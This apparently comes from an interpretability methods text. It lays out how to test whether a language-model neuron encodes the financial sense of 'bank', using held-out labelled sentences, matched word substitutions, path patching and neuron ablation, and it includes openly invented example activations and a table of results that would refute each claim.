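1. Write down the sign of each edge, the path, the expected effect on the output and the smallest effects that would count, before looking at any results.
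2. Collect several hundred held-out sentences in which a clue comes before "bank", and have people label the sense. Take them from at least two collections, and include sentences where the neuron doesn't fire. Compare the graph's predictions with those of a list that contains only "bank".
3. Build matched sentences such as "After asking about the loan, she walked to the bank". Replace "loan" with "gift" and "river", and "bank" with "lender". Also replace an unimportant word, such as "asking" with "talking", to see how much any edit changes the neuron. Measure the pre-activation as well as the activation, since "river" might act below zero.
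4. Add sentences where topic and sense disagree, such as "After asking about the loan, she sat down on the grassy bank".
5. Patch only the path from "loan" through the named head to the neuron, and calculate the proportion explained. Do the same for other heads in the layer.
6. Fix the neuron at its average activation on "bank" and measure the logits of "account" and "shore" separately. Then copy its activation from "loan" sentences into "river" sentences, and the other way round. Repeat with random neurons from the same layer that have similar activations.

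These invented pre-activations show what the matched sentences can reveal:

| Context word | At "bank" | At "lender" |
|---|---|---|
| loan | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| gift | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| river | −0.5 | 0.9 |

Compared with "gift", "loan" adds 2.0 to the neuron's activation at "bank" but only 0.2 at "lender", so its effect is mostly specific to "bank". If it added 2.0 at both, the neuron would be responding to "loan" in general. A real test would need many such sentences, because a single sentence frame could give an unusual result.

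Each part of the graph could fail separately:

| Result | Claim it would refute |
|---|---|
| The graph predicts firing no better than a list containing only "bank" | The context edges help predict when the neuron fires |
| Replacing "loan" matters no more than replacing "asking" | "Loan" has a particular effect on the neuron |
| The neuron fires just as strongly on "grassy bank" after "loan" | The neuron responds to the financial sense |
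| The named path explains no more than paths through other heads | "Loan" acts mainly through that head |
| Fixing or swapping the neuron changes the logits no more than doing so to random neurons | The neuron has a noticeable effect of its own on the next word |

The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because other neurons might compensate. A researcher who found no effect from removing one neuron could remove it together with the neurons that have the most similar write vectors. If "account" then became less probable, and removing the similar neurons alone had a smaller effect, the neuron would probably be one of several with the same function. Ait Hou and Hwa's ablations of sense-selective neurons also removed whole groups at once.
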